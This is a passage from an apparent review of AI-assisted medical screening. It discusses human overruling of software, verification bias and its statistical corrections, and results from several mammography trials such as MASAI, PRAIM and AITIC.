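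The arbitrators were also selective. About 1 in 26 of the roughly 2,400 women for whom they overruled the software had cancer, compared with 1 in 5 of the women finally recalled in the human-and-software arm. If they had accepted every alarm from the software, they would have recalled about 25 more women without cancer for each additional woman with it. That is a poor yield by the programme's usual standards, though some women might accept those odds for the chance of finding a cancer three years sooner.

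Distrust probably played some part. By the end, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they only "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five options. Sossavi and colleagues cite similar evidence from a Swedish trial, in which consensus discussions gave the software's alarms less weight than radiologists'. But the London readers also had a good reason to doubt the software. Many of the women had earlier mammograms, which the software didn't use, and an area that has looked the same for years is less worrying. To separate prejudice from good judgement, a study would need to show arbitrators identical marks and vary only who they think made them.

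Overall, the women were no worse off with the software and arbitration than they would have been with two human readers. Final sensitivity was 49.2% with the software and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. But the arbitrators lost most of the possible gain. For at least some of the 48 women in whom the software had correctly marked a cancer, the final human check overturned a correct decision.

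Outside screening, too, when a human and a machine disagree, the human may be wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study of AI that extracts quality measures from hospital records, in which nearly half of the disagreements with human staff were due to human error.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers who rely on a machine for long enough might become worse at the task. Sánchez searched for direct evidence of this among physicians and found one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. It covered colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. The study measured how often doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived,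 and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

All 19 doctors were experienced, so a drop of that size over a few months would be worrying. But the study only compared two periods, and the patients in the second may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues still found lower detection after the software arrived when they adjusted for some differences, though they couldn't account for every change in the patients or the season. Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may have paid less attention when it was off rather than lost skill, and the study can't show whether the drop would last.

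The study also didn't test how seeing only selected cases affects people. The software highlighted growths during an examination but didn't decide which patients the doctors examined. Radiologists who see only selected cases might lose skill in a different way. Under the 70% cut in Norway, they would get almost as much practice with tumours as before but far less with healthy breasts, and it's unclear how much practice with healthy breasts they need to recognise what is abnormal.

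### Training, feedback and hiding the verdict

Training doesn't make people immune to bad advice from software. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The course may still have helped, but every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, readers said training might help them understand when to trust the software.

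Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every case whether they were right makes the prevalence effect larger. This is probably because the feedback keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. They also describe a mammography experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the effect and made people too ready to report cancer. A hospital could hardly mislead its staff about their errors, but it could make sure they hear about the real ones.

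Another approach is to make targets temporarily common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of common targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. It also increased false alarms. Simply mixing in extra test cases may not be worth the effort, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

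The evidence for hiding the machine's verdict until the reviewer has made a first judgement is mostly indirect. In the eye-tracking study, readers who worked without the software's marks found far more of the cancers the software had missed. Conti and colleagues note that readers in MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial, first looked at each mammogram without the marks. The trial had good results, but we can't attribute them to the order of reading because the trial also changed how many people read each mammogram.

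Hiding where a verdict came from may lead people to correct fewer of its errors. In a random half of cases, Sossavi and colleagues told the second readers who had gone first. When readers knew, they corrected an error in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. They wrongly dismissed 13 cancers, seven when they knew the marks came from software and six when they didn't. Knowing the source seems to have helped them correct errors without making them noticeably more likely to reject a correct mark, though 13 cases are too few to be sure.

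## Why do review records make a pipeline look better than it is?

An organisation that wants to know how well its software filters cases will probably look first at its own records, which are easy to search and describe real work. But it knows the truth mainly about cases the software selected for review. This distorts accuracy figures based on those records, a problem known as verification bias.

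### A filter that never seems to miss

In the running example, the filter passes 600 of 10,000 cases, including 150 of the 200 targets, and the reviewer confirms 135 of those. Suppose a manager calculates the filter's sensitivity from the log of reviewed cases. The log contains only cases the filter passed, so the filter appears to have caught all 135 confirmed targets. This gives a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is 75%.

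The pipeline as a whole also looks perfect, since the reviewer caught every known target. A more careful manager might ask an expert to recheck all 600 passed cases. If the expert found the 15 targets that the reviewer missed, the pipeline's apparent sensitivity would fall to 90%, still above the true figure of 67.5%. The filter would still appear to have passed every target, now 150 out of 150.

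Reviewing more passed cases can't correct this. Each new target found adds one to both the known targets and the targets the filter passed, so the ratio stays at 100%. The confidence interval narrows, however, which makes the figure look more trustworthy. A standard 95% interval for the filter's sensitivity runs from 97.3% to 100% with 135 targets, and from 99.7% to 100% with 1,350. These intervals account for chance, but the error arises because the log contains only cases the filter passed.

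After the recheck, the log correctly shows that a quarter of the cases passed to the reviewer were targets, which helps in judging how much of the reviewer's time goes on false alarms. But it contains nothing about the 9,400 cleared cases.

A log like this also favours the current filter over any replacement. Suppose a new filter would pass 170 of the 200 targets, including 125 of the 135 in the original log. It is clearly better than the old one, but testing it on the log would give a sensitivity of 93%, compared with 100% for the old filter. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests can cause researchers to choose* describes a hypothetical trial that similarly ranks two screening tests in the wrong order. Their true sensitivities are 34% and 43%, but the trial would report 76% and 51%, because everyone who was positive on the first test had a definitive examination, whereas many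 who were positive on the second did not.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that has become standard. It takes the share of targets among the verified cases with a given test result and assumes the same share among the unverified cases with that result. Let N be the number of cases with the result, V the number whose true status somebody has established, and D the number of targets among those. The estimated number of targets in the group is then N × D/V. With + for passed cases and − for cleared ones, the formula is:

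Filter's sensitivity = (N₊ × D₊/V₊) ÷ (N₊ × D₊/V₊ + N₋ × D₋/V₋)

If nobody has verified any cleared cases, V₋ is zero and the formula is undefined. Suppose the firm verifies 940 of the 9,400 cleared cases, drawn at random, and finds 5 targets. The estimated number of targets among all cleared cases is then 9,400 × 5/940 = 50. With the 150 targets among the passed cases, that gives a sensitivity of 150 out of 200, or 75%.

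The correction assumes that, among cases with the same recorded information, the decision to verify a case has nothing to do with whether it is a target. A random draw guarantees this. If staff had instead picked the 940 cases because they looked odd, they might have found 20 targets rather than 5, and the formula would have estimated 200 missed targets and a sensitivity of 43%. The firm could correct the estimate by treating odd-looking and normal-looking cases as separate groups, but only if someone had sorted all the cleared cases that way and verified some of each. The formula can't correct for hunches that staff didn't record.

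Even a random sample can be biased if people can refuse to take part. Gravitt, Paul and colleagues (2010), in *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing in a Cervical Cancer*, gave three screening tests to 2,331 women in rural India. They offered a closer examination to everyone with a positive result and to a random 20% of all the women. Their correction for missing diagnoses assumes that women who refused an examination or biopsy had the same rate of disease as women with the same test results who accepted. In the random group, 61 of the 114 women who needed a biopsy refused it, compared with 45 of 165 in the group called back after a positive test. Willingness clearly varied with the circumstances, and it may also have varied with the women's health.

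### Biopsies of women with normal results

Cervical screening illustrates the correction well because several studies examined women who had tested negative. The two main tests are the Pap smear, in which a laboratory checks cells from the cervix for abnormalities, and the HPV test, which detects the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancers.

Bigras and de Marval (2005), in *The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal is directly proportional*, gave both tests to 13,842 Swiss women. Doctors obtained a usable biopsy from 77% of women positive on either test, but from only 4% of those negative on both. The table shows how many high-grade lesions (the abnormal areas most likely to become cancer) they found. The last column corrects for the missing biopsies by assuming that women without one had lesions at the same rate.

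| Test results | Women | Usable biopsies | High-grade lesions found | Estimated lesions in all women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 302 | 240 | 46 | 57.9 |
| Only HPV positive | 841 | 667 | 34 | 42.9 |
| Only smear abnormal | 191 | 124 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Both negative | 12,508 | 502 | 0 | 0 |

If the doctors had biopsied only women with abnormal smears, their records would have contained 48 lesions, and the smear would have seemed to catch all of them. The HPV test led them to another 34 lesions. The smear's corrected sensitivity was 58.7%, and the HPV test's was 97.0%.

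Verification bias can also make a test look worse than it is. Among women who had a biopsy after a positive result on either test, only 13% of those without a high-grade lesion had a negative HPV test. Specificity calculated from those women alone would make the HPV test look almost useless. Its corrected specificity was 92.4%, because most healthy women had tested negative on both tests and never had a biopsy.

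Finding no lesions in 502 women doesn't prove that there were none among all 12,508 double-negative women. If the true rate were 0.6%, a sample of that size would contain no lesions about one time in twenty. At that rate, the 12,508 women would have had about 74 lesions, and the HPV test's sensitivity would be 57%. Bigras and de Marval give a much narrower range, 91.8% to 99.4%, which matches the result of treating the estimated counts as observed counts. Their stronger evidence is that two other studies, in Costa Rica and China, also found no lesions in double-negative women, bringing the total to 1,926 biopsies. If the rate is similar everywhere, the same calculation gives at most about 19 lesions among the Swiss women and a sensitivity of at least 82% for the HPV test.

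#### The ATHENA trial

ATHENA, an American trial of an HPV test made by Roche, found disease among women whose HPV test and smear were both negative. It invited women with a positive result on either test for a closer examination, along with a random sample of the rest. According to *Performance of carcinogenic human papillomavirus (HPV) testing and HPV16 or HPV18 genotyping* (2011), 274 of the women examined had severe precancer or cancer. The HPV test had flagged 252 of them, a crude sensitivity of 92.0%, and the smear had flagged 146, or 53.3%.

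Sensitivity estimates fell sharply after correction for the women nobody examined. For women aged 30 or over with normal smears, Innolitics' *COBAS HPV TEST*, a summary of the test's regulatory record, gives the HPV test's sensitivity for moderate precancer or worse as 83.2% before correction and 34.5% after it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calculated corrected sensitivities for severe precancer or cancer in the whole trial of 58.3% for Roche's proposed screening procedure and 42.6% for one based on smears. Roche's procedure sends some women with a positive HPV test for a smear before any further examination, so the 58.3% isn't directly comparable with the test's crude 92.0%. *Primary cervical cancer screening with human papillomavirus* (Wright, Stoler and colleagues, 2015) covers three years of follow-up, including repeat tests that could detect cases the first round had missed.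 It reports corrected sensitivities of 76.1% for HPV screening and 47.8% for smears.

These corrections depend on very few women, since only nine of the 274 with severe precancer or cancer had tested negative on both Roche's test and the smear. *Is 58% sensitivity for detection of cervical intraepithelial neoplasia 3 and invasive* (2014), a critical review of the trial, puts the number of undetected cases at roughly 160. The sensitivities and predictive values it quotes from the FDA imply a number closer to 120.

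Sampling explains this. According to the counts in FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2014), doctors examined 892 women from a group of about 32,500 with normal smears and negative HPV results. Each woman in the sample therefore represented about 36, so two or three lesions among them would explain most of the 120. Not all nine cases represent that many women, though. The trial used two other HPV tests to decide whom to sample, and it invited every woman who was negative on Roche's test but positive on one of the others. Each of those women counts for little more than one.

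#### When the biopsy is wrong

Extrapolating from a sample multiplies mistaken biopsy results as well as real lesions, so one mistake can count as 36. Petry, Menton and colleagues (2003), in *Inclusion of HPV testing in routine cervical cancer screening for women above*, examined 250 German women who were negative on both tests. The routine laboratory reading found moderate precancer or worse in five of them. Extrapolated to all the double-negative women in the study, those five would have counted as about 147 cases. Two pathologists then reviewed the slides without knowing the earlier result and found no precancer in any of the five.

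The experts confirmed 46 cases in the whole study, and the HPV test had caught 45 of them, or 97.8%. If they had also accepted the five from the sample, the test would have caught 45 out of about 193, or 23%. A 2% error rate in reading biopsies would hardly matter where disease is common, but among women with two negative tests it can easily produce more apparent cases than real ones.

The same could happen in the running example. Suppose the people who check the 940 cleared cases recognise all 5 targets but also wrongly label 1% of the others as targets. They will report about 14 targets, and the filter's estimated sensitivity will fall from 75% to 51%. A second opinion on each apparent miss would prevent most of this error, and it would take little work because there are only about 14 to check.

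Some of ATHENA's unexpected cases were probably errors of this kind. The critical review describes a recheck of eight biopsies from women with moderate or severe precancer and a negative HPV result, in which the pathologists concluded that five were misclassified. *Surgical staging identified false HPV-negative cases in a large series of invasive* describes a later analysis of 305 severe precancers from the trial that found none truly free of HPV. However, one explanation for the negative results was that the test had missed high-risk types of the virus that were present, and those were genuine misses. The crude figures are therefore too high, although the corrected ones may be too low.

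IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, considers women who test negative for HPV to be at such low risk that studies need not examine a sample of them. That is reasonable when the check is an invasive examination of someone who is almost certainly healthy, but the same reasoning would not justify a policy of never rechecking approved expense claims.

### Biopsies of men with normal PSA

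The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, which was testing a preventive drug, went further than sampling by offering men a biopsy after seven years whatever their level of PSA, a blood protein measured to screen for prostate cancer. At the time, doctors usually recommended a biopsy only if PSA was above 4.0 nanograms per millilitre. Clinics that followed this rule strictly would have found cancer only in men above the cut-off, so the test's sensitivity, calculated from their records, would have been 100%.

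In 2004, Thompson and colleagues reported on 2,950 men who had received a placebo and whose PSA had never exceeded 4.0. Biopsies found cancer in 449 of them (15.2%), including 67 with high-grade cancer. A 2005 analysis of 5,587 men from the placebo group found that a PSA above 4.0 identified only 20.5% of those with prostate cancer.

That figure shouldn't be applied to all men. The trial admitted only men whose PSA was 3.0 or lower at the start, which excluded many whose cancers the test would have detected easily. About a third of the eligible men also had no biopsy. Missing a cancer isn't always harmful, because many prostate cancers grow too slowly to ever cause trouble. But even for high-grade cancers, the test's sensitivity was only about 40%.

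### AI that decides who gets the definitive test

Studies of medical AI often have the same gap. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis of indeterminate* reports that verification bias was the most common source of bias in research on AI for thyroid lumps, because laboratories had generally confirmed the diagnosis only for lumps that surgeons had removed.

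Tuberculosis screening works more like a filter. Software scores a chest X-ray, and people above a threshold give a sputum sample for laboratory testing. In *Beyond overall accuracy*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a large project in the Philippines, which estimated that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would increase the share of laboratory tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9% and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. Chen and colleagues call these figures "pseudo-estimates" because most people whom the software had cleared never had a sputum test. The true number of missed cases could be much higher at both thresholds.

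In a survey in rural South Africa that Chen and colleagues also review, expert radiologists had read the X-rays of 19 of 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis as normal. In Lesotho, the estimated prevalence of the disease ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how researchers handled people without a test result. When the estimated number of cases can triple like this, any estimate of sensitivity depends heavily on which assumption the researchers chose.

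Researchers sometimes use a statistical model to make up for missing checks. In a Kenyan survey of about 62,000 people, only about 8,000 had a sputum test, because the survey required symptoms or an abnormal X-ray first. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* used a latent class model, which estimates how many people have the disease from the pattern of agreement between several imperfect tests. The model uses data from all 62,000 people, but its estimate depends on assumptions about how the tests' errors are related. As the Norwegian mammograms showed, two checks can miss the same cases far more often than chance would predict.

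### Measuring the second of two checks

The records can also make the person who checks what a machine has left look better than they are. In *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased when reporting the results*, Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010) studied trials in which people get a second test if the first is negative, which corresponds to a residual arrangement. They based their calculations on a trial that used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to look for cancers that mammography had not found.

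With their figures, mammography would find 690 of 1,000 cancers and miss 310. MRI would find 220 of those 310 and miss the other 90. Of those 90, 9 would be discovered, and only because a few women choose to have the breast removed. The trial would therefore record 229 cancers that mammography missed, 220 of them found by MRI.

| What the figure describes | MRI's sensitivity |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 cancers | 86% |
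| The 310 cancers that mammography missed | 71% |
| The 229 of those that the trial knows about | 96% |

Ringham and colleagues wanted to know what happens when somebody quotes the trial's result as a measure of MRI in general, so they compare the 96% with the 86% and report that the trial would inflate MRI's sensitivity by 12%. To find out how well MRI catches what mammography misses, the right comparison is with the 71%, which is what the trial's figure would be if every missed cancer eventually came to light. The trial would inflate that sensitivity by about 35%.

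A proofreader's record could mislead in the same way. In the earlier example, software left 50 mistakes in a document and the proofreader found 25. If readers later reported 3 of the others, the publisher would know of only 28 mistakes and would credit the proofreader with catching 89%, when the true share is 50%. If readers reported fewer mistakes, the proofreader's apparent share would be even higher.

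In a filter arrangement, the reviewer's results can mislead even when somebody has carefully rechecked every case passed to the reviewer. In the running example, the reviewer catches 90% of the targets in those cases but would catch only half of the targets in the cleared pile. A manager might expect 90% in both, and so overestimate how much the pipeline could gain by sending the reviewer more of the cleared cases.

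### Selective labels

Computer scientists have met a similar problem in evaluating algorithms that might advise or replace human decision-makers. In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues called it the selective labels problem, using bail as their main example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that person. Anyone comparing an algorithm with the judge therefore has no outcomes for the defendants the judge detained, including those the algorithm would have released. Lenders likewise never find out whether the people they turned down would have repaid.

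In both problems, an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone learns. A filter's log shows false alarms but not misses, while court records do the reverse. If the target is a defendant who wouldn't return to court, the records show which targets a judge wrongly released, but not which detained people would have returned.

The missing information is also harder to recover in a bail case. A radiologist can recheck a cleared mammogram, but no later check can establish whether a detained defendant would have returned to court, because the defendant never had the chance. A court could learn how often such defendants return only by releasing some of them, which is a much more serious step than rechecking a mammogram.

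The Begg and Greenes correction has different problems when applied to judges and to software that filters by a score. Judges may respond to things that never enter the file, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Two people with identical files can then differ in risk, so the outcomes of the one released are a poor guide to how the one detained would have behaved. This problem hardly applies to the software, because it doesn't act on unrecorded impressions. However, the software clears every case below its threshold, so there are no verified cases there to extrapolate from unless somebody deliberately checks some.

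Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved the problem by comparing judges who differ in leniency. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 80. An analyst can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 10 that the algorithm rates as riskiest, and count how many of the remaining 80 failed to return. If that number is lower than among the stricter judge's 80, the algorithm made better choices about whom to detain. The comparison is fair only if the two judges received similar defendants, as they would if the court assigned cases at random.

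A firm that once ran its filter at a looser threshold could similarly use those older records to see which targets a stricter threshold would miss. It still wouldn't know how many targets the looser filter had missed.

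## What happened in cancer screening when a machine chose what people read?

A screening programme can find out what its filter would miss by having people read the mammograms the filter would clear. Several recent studies did this during ordinary screening rather than on old records, but they differ in how much human reading the software replaced. In GEMINI and PRAIM, two people still read every examination. In MASAI, usually only one person did. In AITIC, the software replaced both readers for nearly two-thirds of women, although other radiologists read those examinations in parallel.

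### Two readers for every examination

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen that used software only to add human reading. Two readers judged the mammograms of 10,889 women without seeing the software's results. The software then flagged 1,345 women whom the readers hadn't recalled, and a further human review led to the recall of 55. Eleven of them had cancer, in addition to the 106 women whose cancers routine screening had found. Reviewers most often dismissed a flag because the woman's mammogram showed no notable change from her earlier ones.

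The extra reviews added 6% to the workload. De Vries and colleagues also simulated replacing the second reader with the software whenever the software agreed with the first reader that a woman didn't need to come back. This would have cut readings by 37% without missing any cancer that double reading had found.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a much larger German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged the 56.7% of examinations it rated least suspicious as "normal", and radiologists saw the tag in their worklist before opening the images. It also had a feature called the safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. A radiologist first read these without help. If the radiologist saw nothing wrong, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to confirm or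 change the decision.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077. That led to the recall of 541 women, 204 of whom had cancer. According to the study, these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have flagged some of the women anyway. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because the study had no long-term follow-up.

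Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the software's viewer for each examination, so women weren't assigned to groups at random. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the viewer. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the new viewer and then switched to their old one for the rest, partly because the new one lacked a zoom function that helps with difficult cases. The AI group therefore contained too many easy examinations.

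The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to comparable examinations, based on which radiologists had read them and whether the software had tagged them. After the correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The uncorrected figures were 6.4 and 6.0. The AI group had more recalls than the control group before the correction (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) and slightly fewer after it (37.4 against 38.3). It is reassuring that a check with a sham intervention found almost no effect. But the correction can't account for a radiologist who opened a tagged examination, noticed something odd and moved to the other viewer.

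#### Cancers among the "normal" examinations

The software also scored the control group's examinations, so PRAIM's data can show how many cancers radiologists found among those the software missed, with and without its viewer. Among examinations the software tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group (about 1 in 7,700) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (about 1 in 4,300).

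A gap of this size would arise by chance roughly one time in twenty, and the radiologists' habit of switching viewers could explain some of it. But automation bias would also produce such a gap. Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. They may have read the tagged examinations too quickly to catch the few cancers in them.

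This affects how far we can trust PRAIM's estimate of what would happen if nobody read the tagged examinations. In that estimate, the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers found than the control group, with 15.0% fewer recalls. The calculation subtracts only the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag, but at the control group's rate they would have found about 36. The loss would be small either way, since 36 is only about 2% of all the cancers found in the AI group. Still, a study in which readers can see the machine's result may undercount the cancers the machine misses, because those readers are the only people who could have found them.

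### One reader or two in MASAI

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists looked at the images without the marks before viewing them. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read.

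The trial assigned 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the readings and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

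| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, and MASAI mainly tested whether this led to more interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result was within the margin. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as a reduction due to AI, but the confidence interval is too wide to support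 that.

The gain in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031) but is harder to interpret. Women were randomly assigned to two groups of almost equal size, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. Yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared in that group over the next two years.

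Chance may explain part of the remaining gap of 65. The rest were presumably cancers that would not have been found within two years without AI. Some would have been found at the next screen, and finding those early may help the women. Others might never have caused harm. The extra cancers included 23 in situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and sometimes never do, although about half were high-grade. If the control group had a similar number of undiagnosed cancers, the sensitivity of ordinary double reading was well below 73.8%.

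#### What the low-risk readings achieved

At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial didn't test clearing examinations that no radiologist had read. Gommers told ecancer that, for this reason, the results do not support replacing health professionals. But the trial's interim report, on the first 80,033 women, gives some idea of what radiologists achieved by reading the low-risk examinations.

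| Score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,080 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | about 210 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | about 14 |

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour. At that speed, each of the six cancers in the lowest group took about 100 hours of reading to find. Leaving those examinations unread would have cut the AI group's remaining readings by roughly two-thirds, but missed six of its 244 screen-detected cancers, or 2.5%.

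Clearing low-risk examinations unread could miss more cancers than these results suggest, because the conditions limited what the radiologists could find. They read alone, without marks, and knew that the software had rated the woman low-risk. Lång and colleagues deliberately used the prevalence effect, expecting fewer false alarms among low-risk examinations and fewer misses among high-risk ones. In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång told Allegretto that the team is now running the software on the control group's mammograms. This will show how many cancers two unaided radiologists found among examinations that would have scored 1 to 7, which is a much better measure of how many would be missed if those examinations were cleared unread.

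Reading low-risk examinations also let radiologists respond to information that wasn't in the images. In the AI group, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 happened because the woman had reported a symptom, such as a lump. Software that judges only the mammogram could clear such a woman. A programme that stopped reading low-risk examinations would therefore need another way to pick up symptoms. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)* shows that AITIC avoided this problem by excluding women with symptoms.

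These questions are still open, but according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

### Examinations that nobody read in AITIC

AITIC came closest to testing a real filter. It covered 31,301 women screened in Córdoba, Spain, between March 2022 and January 2024, and Nature Medicine published the results in March 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast* describes the design and gives the counts. Each examination went through two strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI strategy, the same version of the software that MASAI used scored it first. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without anyone reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's support.

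The AI strategy cleared 19,917 examinations (63.6%) in this way. But the standard strategy's radiologists read those too, which made it possible to count some of the cancers the filter would have missed. The standard strategy found 198 cancers, the AI strategy found 228, and together they found 252. The other counts in this table follow from those totals.

| | AI strategy found it | AI strategy's readers didn't recall the woman | AI strategy cleared it unread | Total |
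|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard strategy found it | 174 | 13 | 11 | 198 |
| Standard strategy missed it | 54 | unknown | unknown | at least 54 |
| Known cancers | 228 | 13 | 11 | 252 |

The rule for filters applies directly:

- Filter's sensitivity: 241 of 252 known cancers, or 95.6%
- Readers' conditional sensitivity on the cancers passed to them: 228 of 241, or 94.6%
- System sensitivity: 95.6% × 94.6% = 90.5%

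The standard strategy's sensitivity on the same basis was 78.6%. Of the cancers the AI strategy is known to have missed, 11 were in examinations that the filter kept from the readers, and 13 were in examinations that two radiologists read with the software's support.

The table also lets us separate the filter's effect from that of the software's support. Unaided radiologists found 187 of the 241 cancers that the filter passed, whereas radiologists with support found 228. The support therefore brought a net gain of 41 cancers and the filter lost 11, which accounts for the overall gain of 30. If unaided radiologists had read only the cases the filter passed, and had read them as they did in the standard strategy, they would have found 187 cancers instead of 198, a drop of 5.6%. That is slightly more than the trial's 5% non-inferiority margin. The AI strategy met the margin for cancer detection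 because the support added more detections than the filter lost.

The AI strategy failed on recalls, which rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, a relative increase of 14.8%. The margin was again 5%. Judging from the published percentages, the AI strategy would have recalled about 220 more women than the standard one and found 30 more cancers. These extra recalls would have found cancer at about the same rate as the programme's other recalls, 13% of which led to a cancer diagnosis under either strategy. Some programmes would accept this trade-off, but they would need staff for the extra follow-up tests.

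*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, because the 11 excludes cancers that the AI strategy's own readers failed to recall. The company says that, for 91% of the missed cancers, only one of the two standard readers had detected the cancer. This figure fits 10 of the 11 and suggests that they were subtle. The company also states in its disclaimer that neither its European certificate nor its American clearance covers using the software to clear examinations that no human has read.

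The Córdoba programme recalls a woman if either radiologist wants to, without a consensus meeting, so one reader's suspicion was enough for those subtle cancers to be followed up (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*). In Norway or Britain, consensus or arbitration might have overruled the lone reader in some of those ten cases. The filter would then have caused fewer additional missed cancers, because the programme would have missed some of them without it.

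#### Losses in tomosynthesis

The AI strategy missed 11 cancers in examinations it cleared without a human reading them. Nine were in tomosynthesis examinations, although these made up less than half of those it cleared. Tomosynthesis images the breast in thin slices, so overlapping tissue is less likely to hide a tumour than in the ordinary mammograms the other women had.

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the trial's results by type of image. Based on its workload reductions, the filter cleared about 10,760 mammograms and 9,150 tomosynthesis examinations. There was one known missed cancer per 5,400 cleared mammograms and one per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations. If the risk had been the same for both, nine or more of the 11 known missed cancers would have been in tomosynthesis less than 2% of the time. Chance is therefore an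 unlikely explanation, though 11 cancers are few.

One possible reason is that tomosynthesis shows more detail, so radiologists could have found small cancers on the slices that they would have overlooked on a mammogram. A mammogram might hide the same cancers from both the software and the radiologists, and a cancer that neither finds isn't counted among the known misses. Part of the difference would then come from what the trial was able to count. Another possibility is that the software is worse at ruling out cancer on tomosynthesis. The trial's investigators called for more research on how AI performs with it.

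An earlier study gives some support to both explanations. Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues (2022), in *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis*, ran the same version of the software on tomosynthesis images from 14,772 women in Malmö, who had also had ordinary mammograms. Radiologists found more cancers on tomosynthesis (127) than on mammograms (95). If the software had cleared the lowest-scoring 70% of the tomosynthesis examinations, it would have cleared 13 of the 135 cancers found at screening by either method, or 10%. In the Norwegian records, a 70% cut on ordinary mammograms would have cleared 1.8% of the cancers found at screening. In Malmö, radiologists reading tomosynthesis images found a 10-millimetre cancer that two radiologists reading mammograms had missed, but the software gave the tomosynthesis images a score of 2.

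These losses nearly cancelled out the AI strategy's gains in tomosynthesis. In ordinary mammography, the strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, which is about 28 of the 30 additional cancers in the whole trial. In tomosynthesis, the net gain was only about two. A programme in which people read every tomosynthesis examination with the software's support might have found up to nine more.

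#### Limits of the paired design

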